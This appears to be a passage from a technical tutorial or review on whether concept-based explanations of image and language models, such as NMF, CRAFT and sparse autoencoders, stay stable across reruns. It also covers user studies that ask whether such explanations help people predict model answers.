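Most of the tests so far assume a single fixed dictionary. Suppose an engineer has explained the astronaut photo with "dirt" and "ski pants", then repeats the extraction on the same network and shovel photos. If "ski pants" is missing and another concept ranks first, the difference must come from the method, because the network and photos haven't changed.

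### What can vary, and what to compare

NMF solvers and SAE training usually start from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. An analyst can test how much the concepts depend on this starting point by changing only the seed, and how much they depend on the choice of photos by using a different sample.

Differences are harder to interpret when the analyst changes the number of concepts or the layer. A larger dictionary may split "wheel" into front and rear wheels, which adds detail without contradicting the earlier result. In a convolutional network, the entries of an activation stand for different feature maps at each layer, so concept vectors from different layers can't be meaningfully compared directly. An analyst can instead check whether two concepts have high coefficients in the same photos.

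The analyst can also keep the dictionary of concept vectors fixed and slightly alter the photo. The coefficients, importance scores and maps may then change.

The vectors, the importance ranking and the maps can each be stable or unstable across repeated extractions. Two concepts with nearly equal scores can swap places in the ranking even if their vectors hardly change. A concept's map can change when another concept in the dictionary changes, because both can account for the same part of an activation.

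### Matching two dictionaries

NMF returns concepts in an arbitrary order, so the first concept of one run may correspond to the seventh of the next. The usual stability score therefore pairs up concepts from the two runs before comparing them.

1. Scale every concept vector to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine between each vector in the first dictionary and each vector in the second. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
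3. Pair every concept with exactly one concept from the other dictionary, so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible.
4. Average the cosines of the pairs.

For dictionaries with r scaled vectors wᵢ and w′ⱼ, the score is

S = max over π of (1/r) × Σ wᵢ · w′_π(i),

where π is a way of pairing them. With 25 concepts there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

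Suppose one run returns w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1) from the earlier example, and another returns (6, 2, 5) and (4, 3, 5). The cosines are:

| | (6, 2, 5) | (4, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (2, 0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| w₂ = (0, 1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The best pairing matches w₁ with (6, 2, 5) and w₂ with (4, 3, 5), which gives a score of 0.87. If each new vector were matched to its nearest old one without the one-to-one rule, both new vectors would be matched to w₁, and the score would not reflect how well w₂ had returned.

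### Two perfect factorisations that disagree

The second dictionary consists of the activations of crops 3 and 1. It rebuilds all three crops exactly, just as w₁ and w₂ do. Crop 1 is one unit of (4, 3, 5), crop 3 is one unit of (6, 2, 5), and crop 2 is 0.2 units of each. Both dictionaries give zero error with no negative coefficients, so the NMF objective doesn't favor either one.

The explanations differ, however. With the same head as before, which adds the first and third numbers of the activation, the contributions to the logit are:

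| Crop | Logit | With w₁ and w₂ | With (6, 2, 5) and (4, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 and 3 | 0 and 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 2.2 and 1.8 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 and 2 | 11 and 0 |

In crop 1, the first concept's share of the logit falls from two-thirds to zero. Its coefficient is now zero, so a map of its coefficients would be blank. Averaged over the three crops, the two concepts' contributions change from 6 and 2 to 4.4 and 3.6, so the first concept still ranks higher. A rerun can therefore reverse the explanation of a single image without changing the ranking for the whole class.

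A concept's contribution to a crop can change even when its vector stays the same. Suppose the second run returns w₁ unchanged but replaces w₂ with (4, 3, 5). This pair also rebuilds all three crops exactly without negative coefficients. The first concept has a matched cosine of 1, yet its contribution to crop 1 falls from 6 to 0 because the new second vector alone accounts for the whole activation.

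This small problem has infinitely many perfect solutions because every crop mixes the two concepts. One vector can lie anywhere between w₁ and (6, 2, 5), and the other anywhere between w₂ and (4, 3, 5). If we added one crop that contained only the first concept and another that contained only the second, w₁ and w₂ would be the only directions that fit. The same ambiguity could arise with photos of chain saws if the blade and the engine always appeared together.

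Real activations don't factorise exactly, but several dictionaries may approximate them with almost the same error, and the solver's starting point can determine which one it returns. This may be why the starting point affected FACE's deletion score for "golf" so much.

### New samples of photos

In the *Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues measured how much concept vectors change between subsets of 1,000 images. They extracted concepts from each subset, matched them with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Lower values are better in their table, so the score is presumably 1 minus the cosine similarity.

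| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

On that reading, NMF's average matched cosine on ResNet50 is 0.86. The two dictionaries in the small example score 0.87, so NMF's score doesn't rule out reversals like the one in crop 1. The example doesn't show that such reversals happen in practice, because with three crops and two concepts it is far simpler than a ResNet50.

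The ranking of the methods also needs some care, because some would score higher than others by chance. K-means and NMF return vectors without negative entries when the activations have none, so even unrelated vectors point in broadly similar directions. Two unrelated lists of 2,048 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, though the figure is lower if many entries are zero. Unrelated PCA directions have cosines near 0 because their entries can have either sign.

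K-means has a further advantage because its centres are averages of photos from one class, so they may all resemble the class average. In the earlier example, both centres pointed in exactly the same direction. A method that returned the class average 25 times would be almost perfectly stable but explain nothing. Also reporting the average cosine for randomly paired concepts from the same two dictionaries would make the comparison fairer.

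Fel and colleagues call PCA highly unstable and warn that this could undermine confidence in its concepts. Part of the instability arises when the data vary almost equally in two directions, because a small change in the sample can then rotate PCA's axes within the plane that contains them. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the cosine between each original axis and its match is only 0.71, although the two axes still describe the same plane.

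### New seeds for sparse autoencoders

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues ran each method four times on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, changing only the seed between runs. Higher scores are better here.

| Method | Average matched cosine |
|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 |
| SAE with the λ penalty | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 |

They saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data. The SAEs rebuild activations much better than the two forms of NMF, so the methods with the better reconstructions are also the less repeatable ones. (The same paper proposes archetypal SAEs, which tie the concept vectors to real activations, as a remedy.)

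Near-duplicate vectors may raise the NMF scores. In both NMF dictionaries, the two most similar vectors have a cosine of 0.999, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE. Semi-NMF's vectors also share a common direction that accounts for nearly a fifth of their total squared length, while no direction accounts for even 1% in the TopK SAE. When a dictionary contains many similar vectors, each is easier to match in the next run. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.93 comes from this.

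We can also infer little about CRAFT from these results, because Fel and colleagues tested variants of NMF that allow negative entries, with one large dictionary for all classes. CRAFT uses ordinary NMF and builds a dictionary of perhaps 25 concepts for one class.

### Do half of the concepts disappear?

Fel and colleagues interpret the TopK score "as a first approximation" to mean that half of the concepts remain after a rerun, while the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. The score can't establish this because it is an average of the cosines between matched concepts. It would be 0.5 in that case, but also if every concept came back rotated by 60 degrees and none stayed the same.

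The most similar pair of concepts from two TopK runs had a cosine of 0.99, so at least one concept returned almost unchanged. The paper's main example of a lost concept, the second most important one for "rabbit", had a cosine of 0.58 with its counterpart. That is too low to count as the same concept, but the two directions are far from perpendicular. The nearest of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.12.

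We need the whole distribution of matched cosines to tell whether concepts split into those that return and those that don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined this distribution for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 concepts, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. The matched cosines formed two groups, one for concepts with close counterparts and one for concepts with poor matches, so in this case it is reasonable to say that some concepts return and others don't.

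An SAE learns two vectors for each concept, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose count a concept as shared if both vectors match the same concept in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their concepts. For a larger SAE with 131,000 concepts on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The threshold is fairly low, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Both concept vectors in the small NMF example would easily meet it.

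Even among nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the concepts in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and with more active concepts per activation, and rose with longer training. As on DINOv2, SAEs with the λ penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

A concept that makes sense to people may not return when the extraction is repeated. On average, concepts that appeared in more runs were easier to describe, but there were exceptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its behaviour well, yet its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who saw only the first run would have had no reason to suspect that the concept depended on the seed. For vision models, this means that ten convincing crops of ski pants are weak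 evidence that a "ski pants" concept would return in another run.

### Different axes for the same space

If a concept doesn't return, the information it carried may still be in the new dictionary. In the small example, the vectors w₁ and w₂ lie in the same plane as (6, 2, 5) and (4, 3, 5), so both dictionaries can represent exactly the same activations, using different axes.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each concept in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a concept whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Most concepts returned in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a concept returned in about 75% of the runs.

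This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 study used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and it compared only the decoder vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues then examined the concepts that returned in at most 5% of the runs. Together, these concepts spanned a smaller region of activation space than the stable ones, and the region was largely the same in every run. When the researchers generated synthetic data with known concepts in such a region, the SAEs again found the region but not the original concept vectors. When concepts change with the seed, the SAE may therefore often have divided the same space differently rather than found something new.

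The unstable concepts also mattered less individually. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. This still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable concepts did. Many of the unstable concepts responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

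That is more reassuring for anyone checking whether an SAE captures most of what a language model uses than for anyone using concepts to explain images. The "rabbit" concept without a close counterpart ranked second in importance for its class, so instability in image concepts isn't confined to minor ones. Explanations also depend on individual concepts. If a rerun replaces "dirt" and "ski pants" with two mixtures of them, the dictionary contains the same information, but the engineer will explain the astronaut image differently.

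### Reruns that change something else

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the SAEs in FaCT with the same stability score, comparing dictionaries of equal size that allowed 8, 16 or 32 active concepts at each position. On DenseNet-121, the score was 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at the last one. For comparison, they cite the score of roughly 0.5 that *Archetypal SAE* reports for TopK SAEs with different seeds.

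The comparison is loose because it involves a different network and a different kind of change. It also matters whether FaCT's SAEs started from the same seed, since a shared seed can make separately trained dictionaries look alike. This probably happened in a case that Paulo and Belrose describe, where another team matched SAE concepts between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 language models using SAEs that had all started from the same seed.

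Some methods remove seed variation. In *CPG-PAD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study systems that detect attempts to fool face recognition with printed photos, replayed videos or masks. They cut video frames into crops, run these through CLIP and factorise the activations with semi-NMF, which gives 15 concepts for real faces and 15 for fake ones. Their solver always starts from the same K-means solution, so changing the seed has no effect.

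The extraction was repeated with one to three frames from each video. The average matched cosine was 0.97 for the top five concepts, 0.94 for the top ten and 0.84 for all fifteen, compared with 0.06 for random vectors. These averages imply a mean cosine of about 0.66 for the last five concepts, so they were much less stable than the 0.97 for the top five suggests.

Even the 0.84 may be slightly too high. The team ran each setting with three seeds and averaged over pairs of runs. If that average includes pairs that differ only in their seed, a quarter of the comparisons are between identical dictionaries, and the figure without them would be about 0.79. Extra frames from the same video also show the same face in the same lighting, so adding them is an easier test than collecting new videos.

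A fixed starting point lets another researcher reproduce the result exactly, but it doesn't make the solution less arbitrary. In the small example, a solver that always started in the same place might always return (6, 2, 5) and (4, 3, 5), yet w₁ and w₂ would fit just as well. Researchers have to repeat the extraction from different starting points to find out whether the concepts depend on them.

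### Small changes to the image

A concept explanation of a photo may also change when someone adds an irrelevant detail to the photo. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to retinal images. They used 40 images from four public collections. They chose the three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc) in advance, so the study tests explanations of known concepts but doesn't test concept discovery.

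For each image, they blacked out different combinations of regions and recorded how each concept's score changed. A second model then estimated which regions mattered most. They compared the explanations with and without the added detail using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical explanations and 0 for explanations with nothing in common.

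When the medical segmentation model MedSAM supplied the concept scores, adding the date hardly changed the explanations for the optic disc, which had an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98. For blood vessels, the overlap was 0.66 to 0.72 with the date and 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. The optic disc was usually stable with the logo too, but in one collection its overlap fell to 0.45. For a model that combines images and language, by contrast, adding the date hardly changed the explanations for lesions, while those for the optic disc were among its least stable.

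These numbers are coarse because the method divides each image into only about seven regions. Replacing one region in a three-region explanation lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.5. The logo may also have changed the boundaries between regions.

A change in the explanation can be correct. If the logo alters how MedSAM responds to blood vessels, a faithful map should change too. Networks do sometimes react to such marks, as the VGG-16 filter that responded to watermarks shows. An analyst therefore needs to compare the change in the map with the changes in the concept's score and the model's output.

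The selection rule in TopK SAEs can also cause sudden changes. Suppose the SAE keeps only one concept, and its encoder gives two concepts scores of 3.0 and 2.9. If a tiny change to the photo raises the second score to 3.1, the coefficients jump from (3.0, 0) to (0, 3.1). NMF's coefficients would change gradually, although the gradients used for its maps can jump.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common such switches are in language models. On five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one concept at one layer changed which concepts the SAE at the next layer selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the concepts that entered or left it accounted for roughly three-quarters or more of the squared change in the coefficients. On a pair of SAEs without the TopK rule, concepts that appeared or disappeared accounted for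 only 5%. Removing a concept is a bigger disturbance than altering a few pixels, so these rates don't carry over directly to images.

### From stable vectors to stable explanations

Li also looked at whether explanations still hold when the seed changes. An attribution graph predicts how changing one concept will affect the concepts at the next layer. Transferring such a graph to an SAE with a different seed lost much of it, and the lost part involved concepts just below the cutoff for selection. Here the instability affects the relationships between concepts as well as their vectors.

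For CRAFT, the measurements in the *Holistic Approach* cover only the concept vectors from NMF, so they don't show whether the Sobol rankings or the concept maps would return when the extraction is repeated. The "golf" result suggests that they may not, because the deletion score depends partly on the ranking, but a poor reconstruction can also lower that score.

A direct test would take fairly little computation. An analyst could run CRAFT ten times on the shovel photos with different seeds, and ten more times with different samples of photos. After matching the concepts across runs, the analyst would compare their contributions to "shovel" in each photo and measure how much their maps overlap. Estimating the Sobol indices twice for the same dictionary would also help, because they come from random masks and can vary even if the concepts don't. For the astronaut, the result would be the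 number of runs in which a concept resembling "ski pants" appeared, ranked near the top and marked the legs of the spacesuit.

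## Can concept extraction be made stable, and what does that cost?

An ordinary SAE can place its concept vectors anywhere in activation space, so their final positions depend heavily on the random seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues remove most of that freedom by requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method Cutler and Breiman published in 1994.

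### Concept vectors made of real activations

DINOv2 produces over 250 million patch activations for the ImageNet training images, far too many to average over at every training step. Fel and colleagues therefore summarise them with K-means as 32,000 centres and build the dictionary from those:

D = WC + Λ.

Each row of C is a centre, and each row of D is a concept vector. W holds mixing weights here, not concept vectors as in A ≈ UWᵀ. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1, so a concept vector might be 0.7 times one centre plus 0.3 times another. Λ then adds a small shift, of length at most δ, to each concept vector. Training changes W, Λ and the SAE's encoder but keeps the centres fixed.

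This method is called the archetypal SAE without Λ and the relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) with it. The extra freedom from Λ is needed because K-means centres are averages, so no mixture of them can reach the outermost activations.

Fel and colleagues added the constraint to a TopK SAE and compared it with an ordinary one on DINOv2, using 2,000 concepts.

| Measure | TopK SAE | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
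| R² | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Average matched cosine between seeds | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Average cosine with the nearest real activation | 0.449 | 0.940 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |

The RA-SAE is about as repeatable as the two variants of NMF, and its reconstructions are almost as good as those of the TopK SAE. By these figures alone, making extraction stable sacrifices very little reconstruction quality.

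To test whether the concepts match known objects, the team made twelve sets of collages. Each collage showed four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as gems or books, and each SAE had as many concepts as the collection had objects. For each object, the team found the concept whose coefficient best indicated whether it was present. With DINOv2's activations, these concepts were right 94% of the time for the RA-SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. The difference is more impressive than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. However, an analyst studying ordinary photos doesn't know how many objects or features to expect.

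A second benchmark compared the concept vectors with the weights of a classifier's final layer. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the concept vector closest to the class's weight vector, and averaged the cosines between these pairs. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet50, the average was 0.62 for an RA-SAE and 0.31 for a TopK SAE. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the averages were 0.56 and 0.17. But with only 512 concepts and the same δ, the RA-SAE scored lower on ConvNeXt than the TopK SAE, at 0.12 compared with 0.17.

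This benchmark may favour averages of activations. Training a classifier tends to pull the activations of a class towards that class's weight vector, so the centre of a K-means cluster drawn mostly from one class could score well before any SAE training. Scoring the 32,000 centres alone would show how much the RA-SAE adds.

### How much of the improvement is genuine?

The paper's figures and code suggest three reasons for caution about the rise from 0.542 to 0.927, though Fel and colleagues don't test them.

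The first is that crowded vectors may be too easy to match, as with the NMF variants. Stable rank is the total squared length of the concept vectors divided by the part along their most common direction, so a stable rank of 5.9 means that one direction accounts for 17% of the total. It also means that the average cosine between randomly paired vectors is at most 0.17, so the common direction can't explain most of the score. Tight local clusters could add more to the score, since the matching algorithm would find a close substitute for almost any vector in them.

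Evidence from language models suggests that crowding is less of a problem for stability than one might expect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M and measured each concept's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. When a concept that returned with every seed was compared with one that returned with none, the stable concept was the more crowded one 82% of the time, whereas the team had expected it to be less crowded.

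Lim and colleagues then checked whether matched concepts responded to the same pieces of text. Their responses had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidates. Agreement was highest among the most crowded concepts. The same check on an RA-SAE would show whether its matched concepts respond to the same image patches.

A bigger concern is that the four runs may have started with identical dictionaries. The published code starts the first concept at the first K-means centre, the second at the second, and so on. If the runs shared one set of centres, the seed could affect only the rest of the training. Running K-means again with a new seed before each run would remove the advantage of a shared start.

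The ordinary TopK SAE may also have been unusually unstable. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and got an average matched cosine of 0.836 without any archetypal constraint. They used 4,096 concepts with 40 active per patch, whereas the SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* had about 200 active out of 2,000. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of concepts were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. Allowing fewer active concepts may therefore be a simpler way to improve stability, though it would make the reconstruction less accurate. Nelson and colleagues also found that stability depended heavily on training details, such as how the encoder was initialised.

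Fel and colleagues give an upper bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. If both have r concepts and come from the same data, the bound is 2√r × ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the table of activations. Any two dictionaries made of averages of those activations satisfy this bound, even if they have nothing in common, so the evidence for stability has to come from the experiments.

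### A stable answer can be a mixture

The constraint settles the ambiguity between the two perfect factorisations of the three crops, whose activations were (4, 3, 5), (2, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 5). If an archetypal SAE without offsets or relaxation had to reproduce all three exactly with two concepts, those concepts would have to point along (4, 3, 5) and (6, 2, 5). Every weighted average of the data points lies in one of these two directions or between them, and non-negative sums of any other pair could not reproduce both extremes. Every run would therefore return the same pair, with a matched cosine of 1.

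But suppose the network computes w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1), and neither ever appears alone. Then (6, 2, 5) is a mixture of the two, and the SAE returns it every time. The relaxation helps only if δ is large enough. No weighted average of the three crops comes closer than 1.34 to the line through w₁, so an RA-SAE with δ = 1 couldn't recover w₁ either.

A crop that contained only w₁ would correct the first concept, because w₁ would then be an extreme data point. With real photos, K-means may average such a crop with crops that contain mixtures. Each of the 32,000 centres represents about 7,800 patch activations on average, so a few clean examples of a rare feature may have little effect on a centre made mostly of mixtures.

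The collage benchmark doesn't rule this out, even though no object ever appeared alone in it, because it measures only whether a coefficient reveals that an object is present. A mixture dominated by that object can do this well. An explanation that divides a logit between concepts also needs the right vectors. With the wrong ones, it credits the wrong feature even if each concept is a good detector.

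### Getting different runs to agree

An analyst can train several SAEs and keep the concepts they share, instead of restricting the concept vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2. They pooled the concepts from several runs, removed near-duplicates, estimated how often each concept recurred, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 most repeatable ones. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. An SAE started from the least repeatable concepts remained much worse.

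The method requires training several SAEs, and it discards a real feature if most runs miss it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the further training moved some concepts back towards less repeatable directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

Mutual Feature Regularization goes further by training several SAEs at once and pushing their concepts to match. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) object that this treats the effect of the instability without addressing its causes. Agreement between SAEs that were trained to match is also weak evidence that another SAE, trained independently, would find the same concepts.

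Changing the type of SAE can also make concepts more stable, but the evidence from language models conflicts on which type is better. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with one that used the λ penalty, each with just over 60 active concepts. The share of concepts that reappeared in almost no other run was 0.3% for the penalised SAE and 9.8% for TopK, but the penalised SAE explained less of the variance (83% instead of 89%). Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, while rarely active concepts lowered the penalised SAE's score. Longer training helped on GPT-2 only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), about 8% of the TopK concepts still reappeared in almost no other run.

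### The same dictionary with different coefficients

Most of these remedies aim to make the concept vectors repeatable. Nelson and colleagues prove that this isn't enough, because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still describe an image differently. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), an activation of (3, 3) equals three units each of the first two vectors, but also one unit each of the last two. Both descriptions use two concepts, and they share none.

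Nelson and colleagues therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs, given unlimited data, return nearly the same concept vectors and coefficients, though the concepts' order and signs may differ. By this standard, the TopK SAE's matched cosine of 0.836 on DINOv2 overstates its stability. When Nelson and colleagues matched the concepts from two runs and compared which ones were active for the same patch, the average overlap was 0.519, which corresponds to about 27 shared concepts out of 40.

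They tried three changes, adding each to the previous ones. The first allows negative coefficients, so that the SAE needn't learn separate vectors for opposite directions. The second penalises dictionaries in which concepts that may be active together point in similar directions, since such concepts can easily replace each other. The third computes the coefficients in five steps instead of one. These are the results on DINOv2:

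| Version | Reconstruction error | Average matched cosine | Overlap of active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The best overlap, 0.585, corresponds to about 30 shared concepts out of 40, but reconstruction error is 9% higher. The version with the lowest error is less stable than the TopK SAE on both measures, so no version improves every measure. Negative coefficients are as hard to interpret here as in PCA.

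The full set of changes worked much better on synthetic data with known features. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true concept vectors independently at random, the overlap rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997. They suspect that optimisation is now the main obstacle on real activations, because the five-step encoder can clearly reach lower errors.

They also prove that concept vectors and coefficients are nearly unique if, roughly, the reconstruction error is small, concepts that occur in the same image or in any two images point in sufficiently different directions, and the combinations of concepts vary enough. While checking the proof with the program Lean, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The three crops violate one of the conditions, which is that no two concepts always occur together.

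### Explanations that depend on a near tie

The sudden switches that TopK selection causes are also hard to predict. In the earlier example, an SAE keeps only the stronger of two concepts, with scores of 3.0 and 2.9. If removing a concept at an earlier layer lowers the first score by 0.2, the coefficients change from (3.0, 0) to (0, 2.9). An attribution graph predicts (2.8, 0) because it relies on derivatives calculated before the removal.

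Li measured this error in language models. On one pair of public SAEs for Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 74% of the size of the actual change in the coefficients. Li's alternative, the margin graph, reduced the error to 12% by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the highest ones again.

The margin graph nevertheless predicted the model's behavior less accurately. Li inserted the predicted coefficients into the model and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one, while assuming that the removal had no effect would have given 0.237. When concepts enter or leave the selection, the rebuilt activation tends to change more than the real one, and a change in the part that the SAE fails to rebuild cancels the excess. When concepts are nearly tied for selection, the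 list of active concepts can therefore change abruptly while the network hardly responds.

Near ties at the selection cutoff also account for much of what an attribution graph loses between seeds. Li rebuilt one SAE's graph from another's by writing each concept as a combination of the other SAE's concepts. This recovered 85% of the graph with all of the second SAE's concepts, but only 47% with just the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected concepts closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

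Fixing the initial weights doesn't solve this. Two SAEs that began with the same weights but saw the data in a different order lost 34 percentage points in the same test, almost as much as the 38 points lost between different seeds. Listing the concepts just below the cutoff might be an easy way for an analyst to show which parts of an explanation are close calls.

### Stable and correct concepts

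Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of any SAE and routinely publish a score for it. Otherwise, they say, others can't replicate findings about individual concepts, and people have to interpret the concepts again after every training run. As evidence that consistency is achievable, they report an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, after choosing the settings that gave the highest consistency. The scores ranged from 0.51 for the rarest concepts to 0.96 for the most common.

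Song and colleagues respond to several objections to demanding stability. They attribute one to Paulo and Belrose: SAE concepts are only a useful way of dividing up activations, so there is no reason to expect a unique set. Song and colleagues answer that even a pragmatic division is more useful if its parts are stable. Another objection is that demanding stability could hold back exploratory work. They accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but say it is not enough for claims about causes or safety.

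A later paper by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) supports the first objection. Its co-authors include Fel and Lubana, who proposed archetypal SAEs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, some concepts occupy several dimensions and can be described equally well by different sets of vectors, so SAEs trained with different seeds should be expected to learn different ones. For example, if a model's representations of a wheel seen from different angles fill a plane, a method that always returns the same two vectors in that plane is convenient, but other pairs would be equally correct.

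Song and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data show that unstable concepts can be nearly correct. When they gave an SAE 160 concepts to represent 80 true features, the true features matched its concepts with an average cosine of 0.95, but the concepts from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAE had more concepts than it needed, each run could represent the same feature with any of several good vectors. The three crops show the opposite case, where every run finds the same mixture.

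Repeatability is still a useful check because some failures are hard to see any other way. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the concepts could still score well, but the share of concepts that reappeared across seeds fell sharply.

Two concepts with matching vectors may also do different things in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this on DINOv2 by removing matched concepts and comparing the effects on the output. The share of pairs with matching effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with high cosine similarity. It leaves open whether a concept that passes the test would get the same name in both runs.

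## Do these explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Stability tests compare one extraction with another, so they don't show whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. Most of the user studies described so far, such as the experiments on CRAFT's recursion, asked people to match crops or spot an intruder. Someone can do both well and still be unable to predict the model's answer for a new photo. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that directly tests whether explanations help people make such predictions.

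### Predicting the model's answers

1. A participant studies five photos, each with the model's answer and an explanation of it.
2. The participant then sees seven new photos without explanations and says what the model will answer for each.
3. Both steps happen three times, and the participant can look back at the earlier examples during the tests.

A separate group does the same without ever seeing an explanation. The utility of a method is

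utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them,

so a value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Explanations are hidden in step 2 because they could otherwise give the answer away. The score also depends only on what the model answers, so a participant who correctly identifies an animal gets no credit if the model gets it wrong.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. About 240 per task passed the screening, or roughly 30 for each kind of explanation. They used three tasks:

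- Husky or wolf: the classifier has learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants have to discover this.
- Leaves: the classifier separates two plant families whose leaves have similar outlines, so a layperson has to learn which finer details matter, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Kit fox or red fox: an ordinary ResNet50 often confuses the two species, and participants have to work out when it will go wrong.

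In the husky and fox tasks, half of the model's answers were wrong, so anyone who simply named the animal correctly would score 50%.

One control group saw heatmaps computed from the photo without using the model, to test whether any coloured overlay would help by making people pay more attention. These heatmaps didn't help, and the group's utility was 0.95 for huskies, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes.

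### CRAFT's results

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran the benchmark with ACE and two versions of CRAFT, one showing the concepts with their maps and the other showing only the concepts. Each group had 22 to 32 people. The figures for heatmaps and for people without explanations are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so Fel's team probably reused them.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
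|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky task, people trained with CRAFT correctly predicted 94% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% for people without explanations and 82% for those who saw Grad-CAM. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only about one percentage point, far too small to matter with groups of this size. On foxes, people with CRAFT were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those without explanations.

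### What the maps added

Showing people the concepts alone raised their accuracy on the husky task from 62% to 85%, and adding the maps raised it to 94%. Most of the benefit came from the concepts themselves, but locating them seems to have helped too. This makes sense for a classifier that relies on the background, since a map can show that a concept lies in the snow rather than on the dog.

The maps made little difference on the other tasks. On the leaf task, people who saw only the concepts scored 89% in the last round, compared with 86% for people who also saw the maps. Each photo showed little besides a leaf, so there was less to gain from separating the subject from its surroundings.

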